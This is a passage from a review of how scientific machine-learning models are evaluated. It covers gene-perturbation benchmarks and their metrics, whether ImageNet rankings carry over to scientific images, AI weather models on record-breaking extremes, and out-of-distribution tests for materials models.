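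Xu and colleagues conclude that these fields have not had their "BERT moment", named after the language model that made pretraining the default for text. Their result applies to the foundation models of 2024 and does not rule out better ones.

### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched on

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. They cannot test every gene and combination of genes in every type of cell, so they want models to predict the rest. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep models with deliberately simple baselines.

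In one test, the models were trained on the effects of activating 100 single genes and 62 pairs of genes, then had to predict the effects of activating 62 other pairs. The additive baseline predicts the sum of the two genes' separate effects. If activating gene A raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by 1.5. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline. The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, in which the effect of activating two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. But the deep models were no better at finding interactions than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

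In the other test, the models had to predict the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training perturbations. The best method was the linear model with information learned from perturbations in another dataset. Pretraining on large atlases of ordinary cells helped only a little. More data of the right kind can therefore improve predictions, as defenders of scale would expect. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

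### Can the scores recognise a good prediction?

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attribute such results to the metrics used to score the models. They argue that a useful metric must clearly separate an excellent prediction from an uninformative one. They base the excellent prediction on a repeat measurement of the same perturbation and use the average of all perturbations as the uninformative one.

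A simple example shows how a score can fail this check. Suppose a perturbation changes 10 of 1,000 genes by 1 unit each, and measurement noise adds an average squared error of 0.09 per gene. Predicting no change gives an expected total squared error of 100, with 10 from the affected genes and 90 from noise. A repeat of the experiment gets the 10 genes right but adds its own noise, so its expected error is 90 + 90 = 180, which is worse than predicting no change. If the score counts only the 10 affected genes, the repeat does better, with an expected error of 1.8 compared with 10.9 for predicting no change.

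Miller and colleagues tested 13 scores on 14 datasets and found that common ones, including mean squared error, often failed to distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. On the scores that could distinguish them, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline too.

However, a score that counts only affected genes ignores false alarms. In the example, a model could predict large changes in the other 990 genes without penalty. *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025) points out this drawback and lists at least one for every score it considers. For pairs of genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored only the most strongly affected genes, and the additive baseline still performed best.

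Another flaw makes the average baseline look better than it is. Perturbed cells share some differences from untreated cells whichever gene the biologist targeted, so the average change correlates well with almost every result. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each prediction against the average perturbed cell. Training has a similar problem. Since most genes hardly change, squared error rewards a network for predicting nearly the same response every time, much as it rewards a weather model for blurring rain. *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that giving more weight to the affected genes during training improved the models, which suggests the objective was part of the problem.

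In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 scores. When they compared predicted and measured gene activity directly, weak perturbations looked easiest to predict, because the cells hardly differed from untreated ones. When they scored only the changes in activity, the models did better on strong perturbations. A deep model, PerturbNet, was best at identifying affected genes, but no method worked consistently on new cell types.

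*AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how much better each model predicts than the training average does. On one dataset, a simple regression using pretrained descriptions of proteins correctly predicted the direction of change for about 2.3 more genes per 100 than the average did (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 3.2). It showed no gain on a second dataset, and the result on a third was inconclusive. The paper also found that some widely used scores stay the same when the gene labels are shuffled, so a high score on these measures does not show that a model identified the right genes.

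*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) traces another error to the scoring procedure. Many models produce one average profile per perturbation, but the procedure requires many cells, so researchers copy the profile. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent observations. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this makes the test statistic about 7.6 times larger, so even tiny predicted changes can count as significant. On one common score, the top-ranked model changed in 86.7 per cent of cases when the number of genes considered rose from 50 to the maximum.

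They then ranked the models using small numbers of genes, where this error matters little. A random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees, ranked first when it used a database of known gene functions. It ranked second when it used gene descriptions from a foundation model. Pretraining can therefore produce useful information even if a simpler method is better at turning it into predictions. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), a review, describes the overall dispute as unresolved and recommends choosing scores that suit the intended application.

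### Hidden tests and common tasks

One remedy is to have someone other than the developers run the evaluation. In a common task framework, an organiser sets a shared task, keeps the test answers secret and scores every entry in the same way. McGreivy and Hakim recommend the protein-folding contest CASP as an example to follow. They want challenges that standard methods cannot solve, or can solve only with great effort, and whose solutions scientists can check and would value. Such challenges leave developers no standard method to beat, so they cannot choose a weak one for comparison.

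*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, presents a shared framework for testing models on data that include sea-surface temperatures and solutions to chaotic equations. Each model receives 12 scores, which cover short and long forecasts, noisy data, small training sets and extrapolation to new parameter values. The framework also displays how many times each team has submitted, to discourage teams from resubmitting until they get a good score by chance.

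The first contest in predicting gene perturbations showed that a hidden test set does not guarantee a good evaluation. The organiser, the US-based Arc Institute, used three scores, according to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on one of them, the average error over all genes. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores. Participants also discovered that they could raise one of those by making all their predicted changes larger. The winning team added simple statistics to its pretrained network after finding that AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines.

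For the second contest, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set out six scores and a harder task. Teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they received no perturbation data, but could train on any other data, including their own. The sequencing company Illumina (2026) won and credited its Billion Cell Atlas. According to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers. The ranking therefore probably reflects access to data as much as model design. To compare architectures, the organisers would have to give every team the same training data.

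### What poor evaluation cannot explain

Weak baselines cannot account for some successes, because the models were compared with strong alternatives. AIFS held up against ECMWF's physics-based model, and AlphaFold 3 held up against docking programs.

Poor evaluation also does not explain why a model fails a careful test. The infrared network failed such a test on prostate tissue, as did the two interatomic potentials with a short cutoff on caesium. Better tests can reveal these faults, but correcting them requires changing the training objective or the architecture.

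Even a fair test cannot always identify the best model. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers would have scored almost the same on a hidden test set of ordinary photographs, although they performed differently on pixelated images. Similarly, a fair test at one hospital can miss differences between models that matter at the next.

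## Do standard benchmark scores predict results in a scientific field?

A scientist who needs a network for a new kind of image cannot try every architecture, but might use existing ImageNet scores to choose one. The scores themselves might carry over, so that a network with 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet is about as accurate in the new field. Or only the ranking might carry over, so that the best network on ImageNet is also the best there. Suppose two networks score 80 and 75 per cent on ImageNet, but 60 and 55 per cent on satellite images. Only the ranking has carried over, so the scientist could use ImageNet to choose the better network but not to judge whether it is accurate enough to rely on.

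Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, require separate evidence for two claims: that benchmark scores predict accuracy on other problems, and that model rankings carry over to them. They conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to accuracy on other image-classification problems, but that there is much better evidence that the rankings carry over.

### New photographs, same ranking

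Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second ImageNet test set. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, took photographs from the same website and period, and ended up with 10,000 new images. Existing networks lost roughly 11 to 14 points of accuracy on them, but the order of the networks hardly changed. A simple formula related the two accuracies, in per cent:

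new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3 per cent on the original images. The formula gives 66.7 per cent for the new images, and the network scored 67.0 per cent.

The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, which is why the slope is above 1. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their networks to the same test images for years, the newest networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder, because keeping only the easiest ones restored the original accuracies almost exactly. A small difference in how people select photographs can therefore move a score by more than ten points. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, also found a large drop on a dataset whose creators selected images by caption alone. They argue that people who select images by looking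 at them tend to keep stereotypical and overly simple ones.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested the ranking much more severely in *ImageNot*. Their dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, like ImageNet, but is otherwise as different as they could make it. It shares no classes with ImageNet, and software chose the images from a huge web collection by caption, so many labels are wrong. They trained nine architectures on it from scratch, ranging from AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to recent transformers and convolutional networks.

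Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in the same order. The relative improvements were also about the same size. On both datasets, the best architecture was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet. Researchers who know the expected ranking might unconsciously keep adjusting the training until they get it, so Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the rules for tuning in advance.

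This result is strong evidence against the claim that researchers have selected architectures that suit only ImageNet's particular images and classes. It does not test the broader claim by Oh and colleagues that these architectures suit photographs, because ImageNot also consists of ordinary web pictures, with three colour channels and a million labelled examples.

### Images collected for a purpose

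Earlier research found that networks that scored higher on ImageNet also did better on 12 other datasets. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 came from the web. They chose six datasets collected for practical purposes and fine-tuned 19 ImageNet-pretrained networks on each.

Across all networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better. The relationship was much weaker among networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70 per cent. The table shows how many points the score on each dataset rose, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every ten-point increase in ImageNet accuracy.

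| Dataset | Gain per ten ImageNet points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in cells (microscope images) | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap images | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The correlation is highest for melanoma, so the ImageNet ranking is some guide to the better network there, but choosing that network brings only a very small gain.

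A flat line could also mean that a task is so easy that every decent network has reached the limit. Fang and colleagues checked this for diabetic eye disease, using a public contest that scored agreement with doctors on a scale where 1 is perfect. The winning entry scored 0.936. Their ResNet-50 reached 0.896 after they added larger images, extra data and more random alterations of the training images. The much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890 with similar changes, so a network that was better on ImageNet did not improve the result even though the task left room for improvement. Stronger random alterations alone raised the score by about 0.03, far more than a newer architecture did.

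### Forty-six networks on ecology tasks

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 pretrained networks on nine ecology tasks, such as naming plants from museum specimens and recognising animal behaviour in drone videos. ImageNet accuracy explained only 34 per cent of the variance in the networks' average scores on these tasks. Spearman's rho between the ImageNet and ecology rankings (1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.55 for all 46 networks and 0.42 for those above 75 per cent on ImageNet.

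These figures are quite uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the explained variance runs from 20 to 58 per cent. For rho, it runs from 0.45 to 0.64 among all networks and from 0.15 to 0.65 among the better ones. The apparent decline in rho among the better networks may therefore be due to chance. The paper is also inconsistent, since one passage gives a fall in rho from 0.82 to 0.55 above the 75 per cent threshold.

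Stevens also estimates how often, of two networks, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on the ecology tasks. The formula, ½(1 − ρ), gives about 22 per cent for all networks and 29 per cent for the better ones. It is exact for Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, but not for Spearman's rho (ρ). For example, if four networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ImageNet and 2, 1, 4, 3 on ecology, rho is 0.6 and the formula gives 20 per cent, but two of the six pairs (33 per cent) are in the wrong order. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the rates for BioBench are about 31 per cent for all networks and 36 per cent for the better ones. The ImageNet ranking therefore predicts ecology results less well than Stevens suggests, though still better than chance.

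For all of these results, Stevens kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on each network's output. This measures how useful the existing features are, but underestimates what a network could do after fine-tuning. In recognising individual beluga whales, for instance, no family's leading network scored above 9.2 out of 100, while the best published method scored 66.5. Fine-tuning might also change the ranking.

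The networks also differ in their training data. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on images of living things, has 80.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and averages 41.7 on the ecology tasks. DINOv2, a general-purpose network, has the same ecology average but 86.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. AIMv2, also general-purpose, matches DINOv2 on ImageNet but averages only 36.9 on the ecology tasks. BioBench is therefore a better guide to choosing a pretrained network than to choosing an architecture. Even so, choosing the ImageNet leader among these families, SigLIP 2, would also have given the highest ecology average.

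### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Engineers often have far fewer examples than ecologists. *PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) compared 66 models on seven engineering tasks, training each model on four amounts of data. In six of the tasks, the best model changed with the amount of data. The table shows five tasks that used the same four training sizes.

| Task | 20 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
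|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a number from an image | SimpleCNN | SimpleCNN | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| Predict a field, such as pressure, from an image | U-Net++ | U-Net++ | U-Net++ | FPN |
| Generate a 3D shape | DeepSDF | DeepSDF | DeepSDF | PointFlow |
| Predict a number from a 3D shape | Point Transformer-Small | DGCNN | Point Transformer-Small | Point Transformer-Small |
| Predict a field from a 3D shape | GeoFLARE | GeoFLARE | GeoFLARE | GeoFLARE |

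ConvNeXt ranks near the top on both ImageNet and ImageNot. A version of it won here with 100 or 200 examples, but with 20 or 50 it lost to a plain convolutional network with 1.5 per cent as many weights. Lee and colleagues tested GeoFLARE only on the car dataset its developers built it for, so its lead is less impressive than it looks.

After training on 20 car wheels to predict a wheel's mass from its shape, the Point Transformer, with 12.1 million weights, predicted the same mass for every wheel, close to the average. A narrower version with 0.8 million weights reached an R² of about 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The larger network might have done better with other training settings, since Lee and colleagues took each model's settings from its original paper and did not adjust them for tiny datasets.

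Pretraining on photographs helped only on similar tasks. DPT-Hybrid, a network with 122 million weights pretrained to estimate depth in photographs, performed best at estimating depth in wheel images when training examples were fewest. DPT-Hybrid and another network with similar pretraining predicted pressure in a porous material less accurately than the average did, at every training size. Their R² fell as low as −10, so their squared errors were 11 times those from predicting the average. A U-Net with 7.8 million weights and no pretraining gave usable results on all four image datasets.

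A model can also rank first when none of the models is useful. For the vibration patterns of a metal bracket, every model did worse than always predicting the average, at every training set size.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a model's standing in academic research only weakly predicts its ranking on small engineering datasets. They took that standing from the original papers as a rough guide rather than measuring it, so there is no correlation to compare with the one from BioBench. The evidence that rankings change with the amount of data is firmer, because they varied that amount directly. The top models were also fairly stable, since averaging repeated training runs changed the winner in only one of 28 combinations of task and training size, though some models had no repeat runs.

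All three researchers work at Narnia Labs, the South Korean company that hosts the leaderboard. They left the company's own models out of the published rankings, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still chose the tasks and designed the scoring method.

### Why some rankings hold and others do not

The disagreement is probably partly due to the range of networks in each comparison. AlexNet is so much less accurate than modern networks that it will rank last on almost any dataset, while networks within a point or two of each other can easily swap places. But this probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Recht and colleagues tested more than 60 networks, many of them very close in accuracy, and still found few changes in order.

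Model rankings on ImageNet held for web photographs but weakened for images from microscopes, satellites and clinics. Camera-trap images are a partial exception, perhaps because ImageNet also contains many animals.

The studies also used different amounts of training data. ImageNot has a million images, the datasets that Fang and colleagues chose have about 3,000 to 46,000 training images, and most PhysicsBench tasks have 20 to 200 examples. PhysicsBench shows that the amount of data can change a ranking even when the kind of data stays the same.

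Pretraining on ImageNet is a less likely explanation for the weak correlation. Fang and colleagues cite an experiment that tested 500 convolutional networks on a different group of datasets, several of which did not come from the web. Accuracy on those datasets correlated poorly with ImageNet accuracy when the networks were trained from scratch, and better when they started from ImageNet weights.

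Good evidence therefore supports Freiesleben and Zezulka's favourable view of rankings for everyday photographs with plenty of labels. For scientific images, nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the images from the effect of small datasets. Training the nine ImageNot architectures from scratch on a scientific dataset and on an equally small part of ImageNet could do so. If the usual ranking broke down on both, the shortage of data would be enough to explain it, and defenders of scale would have a good case. A breakdown only on the scientific images would support the view that the architectures do not suit them.

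### Testing where the model will work

O’Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* that in open-ended tasks, test images almost never vary in all the ways that images in use do. In camera-trap photographs, for example, the distance, angle, background and other species present can combine in too many ways for any test set to cover. They cite a network trained on more than three million camera-trap images from 18 studies in the United States. It was about 97 per cent accurate on images like those it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to as little as 36 per cent on other datasets from the same region.

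They also call most, if not all, current measures of transferability severely misleading outside tightly controlled settings. The evidence supports this claim for scores, but the claim is too broad for rankings, which held on both the second ImageNet test set and ImageNot despite a large drop in accuracy.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also recommend online tools that let users try a model on their own labelled images before adopting it. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, Murray says that a model can work badly while seeming very confident, so users may not notice the problem without such a test.

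A small local test can expose a large fall in accuracy, such as from 97 to 36 per cent, but it usually cannot show which of two good networks is better. If a network gets 80 of 100 local images right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy extends about eight points either way.

Even an accurate local score may measure the wrong thing. In *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models*, Chan, Brookes and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should also score models on the quantity biologists want to know. One of their examples is a chimpanzee survey in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, where ecologists estimate the population from how often chimpanzees appear on camera and at what distance. Chimpanzees that stop to inspect the camera stay in view longer and inflate the estimate, so an expert removes those clips.

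Chan and colleagues trained a network to find the clips instead. It scored 87.8 per cent on a standard measure of precision, but only 74.0 per cent for the clips that showed a reaction. With no clips removed, the survey estimate was 2,575 chimpanzees. Removing the clips selected by the expert lowered it to 1,680, while removing those selected by the network lowered it to 2,029, 21 per cent above the expert-based estimate. Under a different assumption about how detection declines with distance, the excess was 14 per cent.

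The network therefore removed only a little over half of the bias. The survey itself is a much larger source of uncertainty, since the interval around the expert's estimate runs from 578 to 3,235. Recording more videos would narrow that interval but would not correct the network's bias. Some of the network's error may come from the new location, because its training images did not include any from those cameras.

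Their other example is the direction in which pigeons look, which researchers infer from points on the head. Suppose two points are 20 mm apart and a network places each 2 mm to one side. The line between the points keeps its angle if both errors are in the same direction, but turns by about 11 degrees if they are in opposite directions. The average position error is the same in both cases.

This difference can affect which model a biologist should choose. Earlier researchers had recommended 3D-ViTPose because it located points slightly more accurately than 3D-DLC. But its median error for the horizontal turn of the head was 5.4 degrees, above the 5 degrees that Chan and colleagues consider acceptable, while 3D-DLC's was 2.4 degrees.

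A mediocre score can also be good enough. Chan and colleagues cite a network that correctly identified Central African mammals and birds only 78 per cent of the time. Its labels still led to the same conclusions as expert labels about how many species were present, where they lived and when they were active.

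## Do the models hold up outside their training range?

A local test can only use conditions that have already occurred. Weather services also need to forecast heat greater than any recorded in the region, and chemists want predictions for compounds that nobody has made. Both require extrapolating beyond the range of the training data.

Extrapolation is easy to recognise when a model has a single input, but with many inputs it is hard even to tell where the training range ends. Zhang and colleagues show several one-input networks that fit their training data almost perfectly between −2 and 2 but behave arbitrarily outside that interval.

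### The edge of the training data

The training data from a weather station might contain three kinds of day: 10 degrees with a wind of 2 metres per second, 10 degrees with a wind of 10, and 30 degrees with a wind of 2. A day with 28 degrees and a wind of 9 is within the range of each variable but resembles none of the training days. It is well outside their convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. Here the hull is a triangle, and at 28 degrees it only includes winds up to 2.8 metres per second.

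In high dimensions, finding the hull takes too much computation, and Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that new data very probably fall outside it anyway. Checking each variable separately is easier, but it also flags almost everything as extrapolation, so it doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones. For example, a global temperature map on a quarter-degree grid has 1,038,240 values. Even if the climate were stable and the maps were independent, a new map compared with the roughly 57,000 six-hourly maps from 1979 to 2017 would set a record high or low in about 36 places on average.

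Zhang and colleagues therefore tested individual records instead of whole maps. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the most extreme temperatures and winds in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the training period of the AI models. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, excluding Antarctica. Only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures tested was a heat record, so even large errors on records would hardly change the overall average error.

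### Record-breaking weather in 2020

One study compared three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS. Over all days, GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than the IFS at most forecast lengths, and all three AI models had lower wind errors at nearly all of them. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the IFS had lower errors at almost every forecast length. Its lead was largest in the first few days, and the results for 2018 were similar.

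In two-day forecasts, the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. A ceiling on the forecasts would produce this pattern. If a network never predicts more than the old record of 40 degrees, its forecast is 1 degree too low when the temperature reaches 41 and 5 degrees too low at 45. The AI models also predicted too few records. The IFS underestimated heat and wind records too, but much less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

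### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken can reward bad forecasting, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the record is 41 degrees and, after a certain weather pattern, the next day's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42. A forecaster who always predicts 42 after that pattern will be wrong half the time, but will look perfect if judged only on the days that broke the record.

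| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, record days | Tail score, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40, the average | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Always 42 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One run, 38 or 42 at random | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Ensemble, half 38 and half 42 | 4 (for its mean) | 4 (for its mean) | 0.25 |

Always forecasting 42 looks perfect on record days but gives a false alarm on all other days. The tail score penalizes those false alarms. It raises every forecast and outcome below the record to the record, then applies the continuous ranked probability score that WeatherNext 3 uses in training. The calibrated ensemble gets a lower score than the constant forecast, and lower is better.

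A network trained on squared error learns to forecast the average, so its forecasts will be too low on most record days. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that selecting more extreme outcomes increases this shortfall, even for a perfect forecast of the average. The nearly linear errors therefore do not prove that there is a ceiling.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they made two further checks. First, they measured precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that a model predicted. They shifted all forecasts up or down to trace how each model's precision changed with its recall. The IFS had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. Second, they compared errors only where both the IFS and an operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record, and the IFS was again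 more accurate.

In the table, a single run drawn at random from the possible outcomes does worse than the average even on record days, with a squared error of 8 against 4. Critics' objection that a single physical run is a different kind of forecast from an average is therefore incomplete. To do better than the networks on those days, the IFS must either lean towards extremes or contain information that the networks lack.

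Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to separate these possibilities. They used the same three AI models and the same year, but first converted each model's forecasts into probabilities. For example, if a model forecasts 39 and the temperature usually turns out to be near 42, the conversion corrects for that. After this conversion, GraphCast beat the IFS on the tail score for every variable, type of record and forecast length.

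However, the conversion used the 2020 outcomes, including the records themselves. The result therefore shows that GraphCast's forecasts distinguish dangerous days from ordinary ones, but not that GraphCast can predict an unprecedented temperature by itself. In a parallel study of 2022, all the models had the same starting data and the same test data. After conversion, the IFS was still best at short forecast lengths, but no longer consistently better at longer ones. Biegert and colleagues attribute most of the differences in ranking to miscalibration, with the AI models missing too many records and the IFS giving too many false alarms.

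The choice of test data also affects the results. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and the IFS against ECMWF's own operational analyses, which is common practice. When they repeated it with operational AI models and a single test dataset, the IFS still performed better. Van Velthoven and colleagues redid the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records, the AI models had lower two-day errors when scored against ERA5, while the IFS had lower errors when scored against the operational analyses. For wind records, the IFS had lower errors against both, so the evidence of a weakness in the AI models is firmer for wind than for temperature.

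### Newer models

All three AI models date from 2022 or 2023. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher not involved in the study, called them an "older generation" when quoted in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Each produces a single forecast instead of a range of possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because those models learn from the same historical data. They also left out rainfall, because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases.

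Two studies from October 2026 mostly contradict that expectation. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the 50-run IFS ensemble. They scored the forecast probability of a heat record in 2022 by its squared difference from the outcome, which was 1 if a record was set and 0 if not. On forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the IFS and GenCast 21 per cent better.

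Even the warmest IFS run was too cool in 39 to 45 per cent of heat records, depending on forecast length, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the IFS figure to 9 to 16 per cent, so many of these misses came from correctable errors. The corrected IFS still gave less accurate probabilities than either AI model.

The test may be easier than it appears, because Wessel and colleagues count records against the years 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2's training data run to 2021 and may include some of the record temperatures. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by using records up to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, on a coarser grid. The table shows how much better the AI ensembles' tail scores were than those of the IFS ensemble, with ERA5 as the truth.

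| Records in 2022 | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18 to 34% better | 2 to 10% better |
| Cold | 34 to 41% better | 9 to 17% better |

For wind, three of the four models were 16 to 19 per cent better two days ahead, while the small GenCast was 29 per cent worse.

They then raised the threshold above the old record by a margin measured in standard deviations of that month's yearly extremes. At two standard deviations, the AI ensembles' advantage for heat two days ahead grew to between 55 and 62 per cent. They gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms, because the IFS ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. On the 28 occasions when such heat occurred, three of the four AI ensembles had worse tail scores than the IFS.

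The results for cold are better evidence that AI models can forecast beyond old records. All four AI ensembles did better than the IFS on the 203 cases at the same margin. WeatherNext 2's average tail score was 0.38 degrees, against 0.74 for the IFS. Even 203 cases may come from only a few cold spells, because neighbouring grid cells often break records together.

Datasets differ on which heat records were broken. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The IFS ensemble gave better three-day probabilities of heat records than either AI model when ERA5 was taken as the truth. The AI models again did better, by 7 and 10 per cent, when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. But every run of the AI ensembles was too cool for about half of the heat records at those stations.

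### Removing the strongest storms

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of missing examples, because the models differ in many other ways. To isolate that effect, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the training data but kept the architecture fixed in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

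1. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.
2. One version received all the data. For another, they removed tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 everywhere. For two more, they removed them only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific.
3. They tested every version on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All versions of the model were about equally accurate on global weather, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed a difference between them. But the version trained without any strong storms could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. Sun and colleagues did find signs that the model could apply what it had learned from strong storms in one ocean to those in another.

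*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a similar result for a much simpler system, three equations for convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. A network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of its typical states, but did very badly on any part left out of training.

The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 shows that a local record can fall within the range of a global model's training data. The rainfall was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and the AIFS predicted it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar weather systems elsewhere in the training data, and call the effect "translocation" to distinguish it from true extrapolation. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh called this kind of transfer "an encouraging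 finding that was not expected".

A single event cannot show how often translocation works. In July 2021, rain in the Chinese province of Henan broke a national hourly record. GraphCast predicted the rain's location better than the IFS did but underestimated the total more. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and at one point the temperature fell by 13.8 degrees in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than operational physics-based models did, but they did not reproduce its sharpness. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which helped with the timing but might also have hidden what was unusual about this one.

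Newer models also predict the positions of tropical cyclones better than their strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the IFS ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. This error may come from the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. Developers first trained FGN on ERA5, which also underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Even after they fine-tuned it on ECMWF's operational analyses, its wind speeds remained closer to those in ERA5.

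### New elements and familiar chemistry

Materials scientists often test extrapolation by leaving a whole class of materials out of training, such as every compound that contains iron, and then testing the model on that class. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 such tests and found that most do not require extrapolation.

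The study used three databases of calculated material properties, with between 76,000 and about a million entries each. Each test left one group of at least 200 materials out of training: those containing a particular element, those containing elements from a particular row or column of the periodic table, or those with a particular class of crystal symmetry. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The models ranged from decision trees to ALIGNN, a graph network, and LLM-Prop, a language model that takes text descriptions of crystals as input.

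In one database, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85 per cent of the elements left out of training, compared with 68 per cent for a simple method based on decision trees. The exceptions were mainly nonmetals such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, R² fell below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the correct values, so they could help to rank candidate materials.

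Most left-out elements were easy for the models because they describe an element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which place a missing metal between its neighbours. Li and colleagues confirmed this with about 1,200 structures made only from the six metals from chromium to copper. When they left out one metal, the tree-based method still had an R² of 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split. LLM-Prop treats each element's name as a separate word, with no built-in information about which elements are similar, and was the worst model in most of the tests that left out an element.

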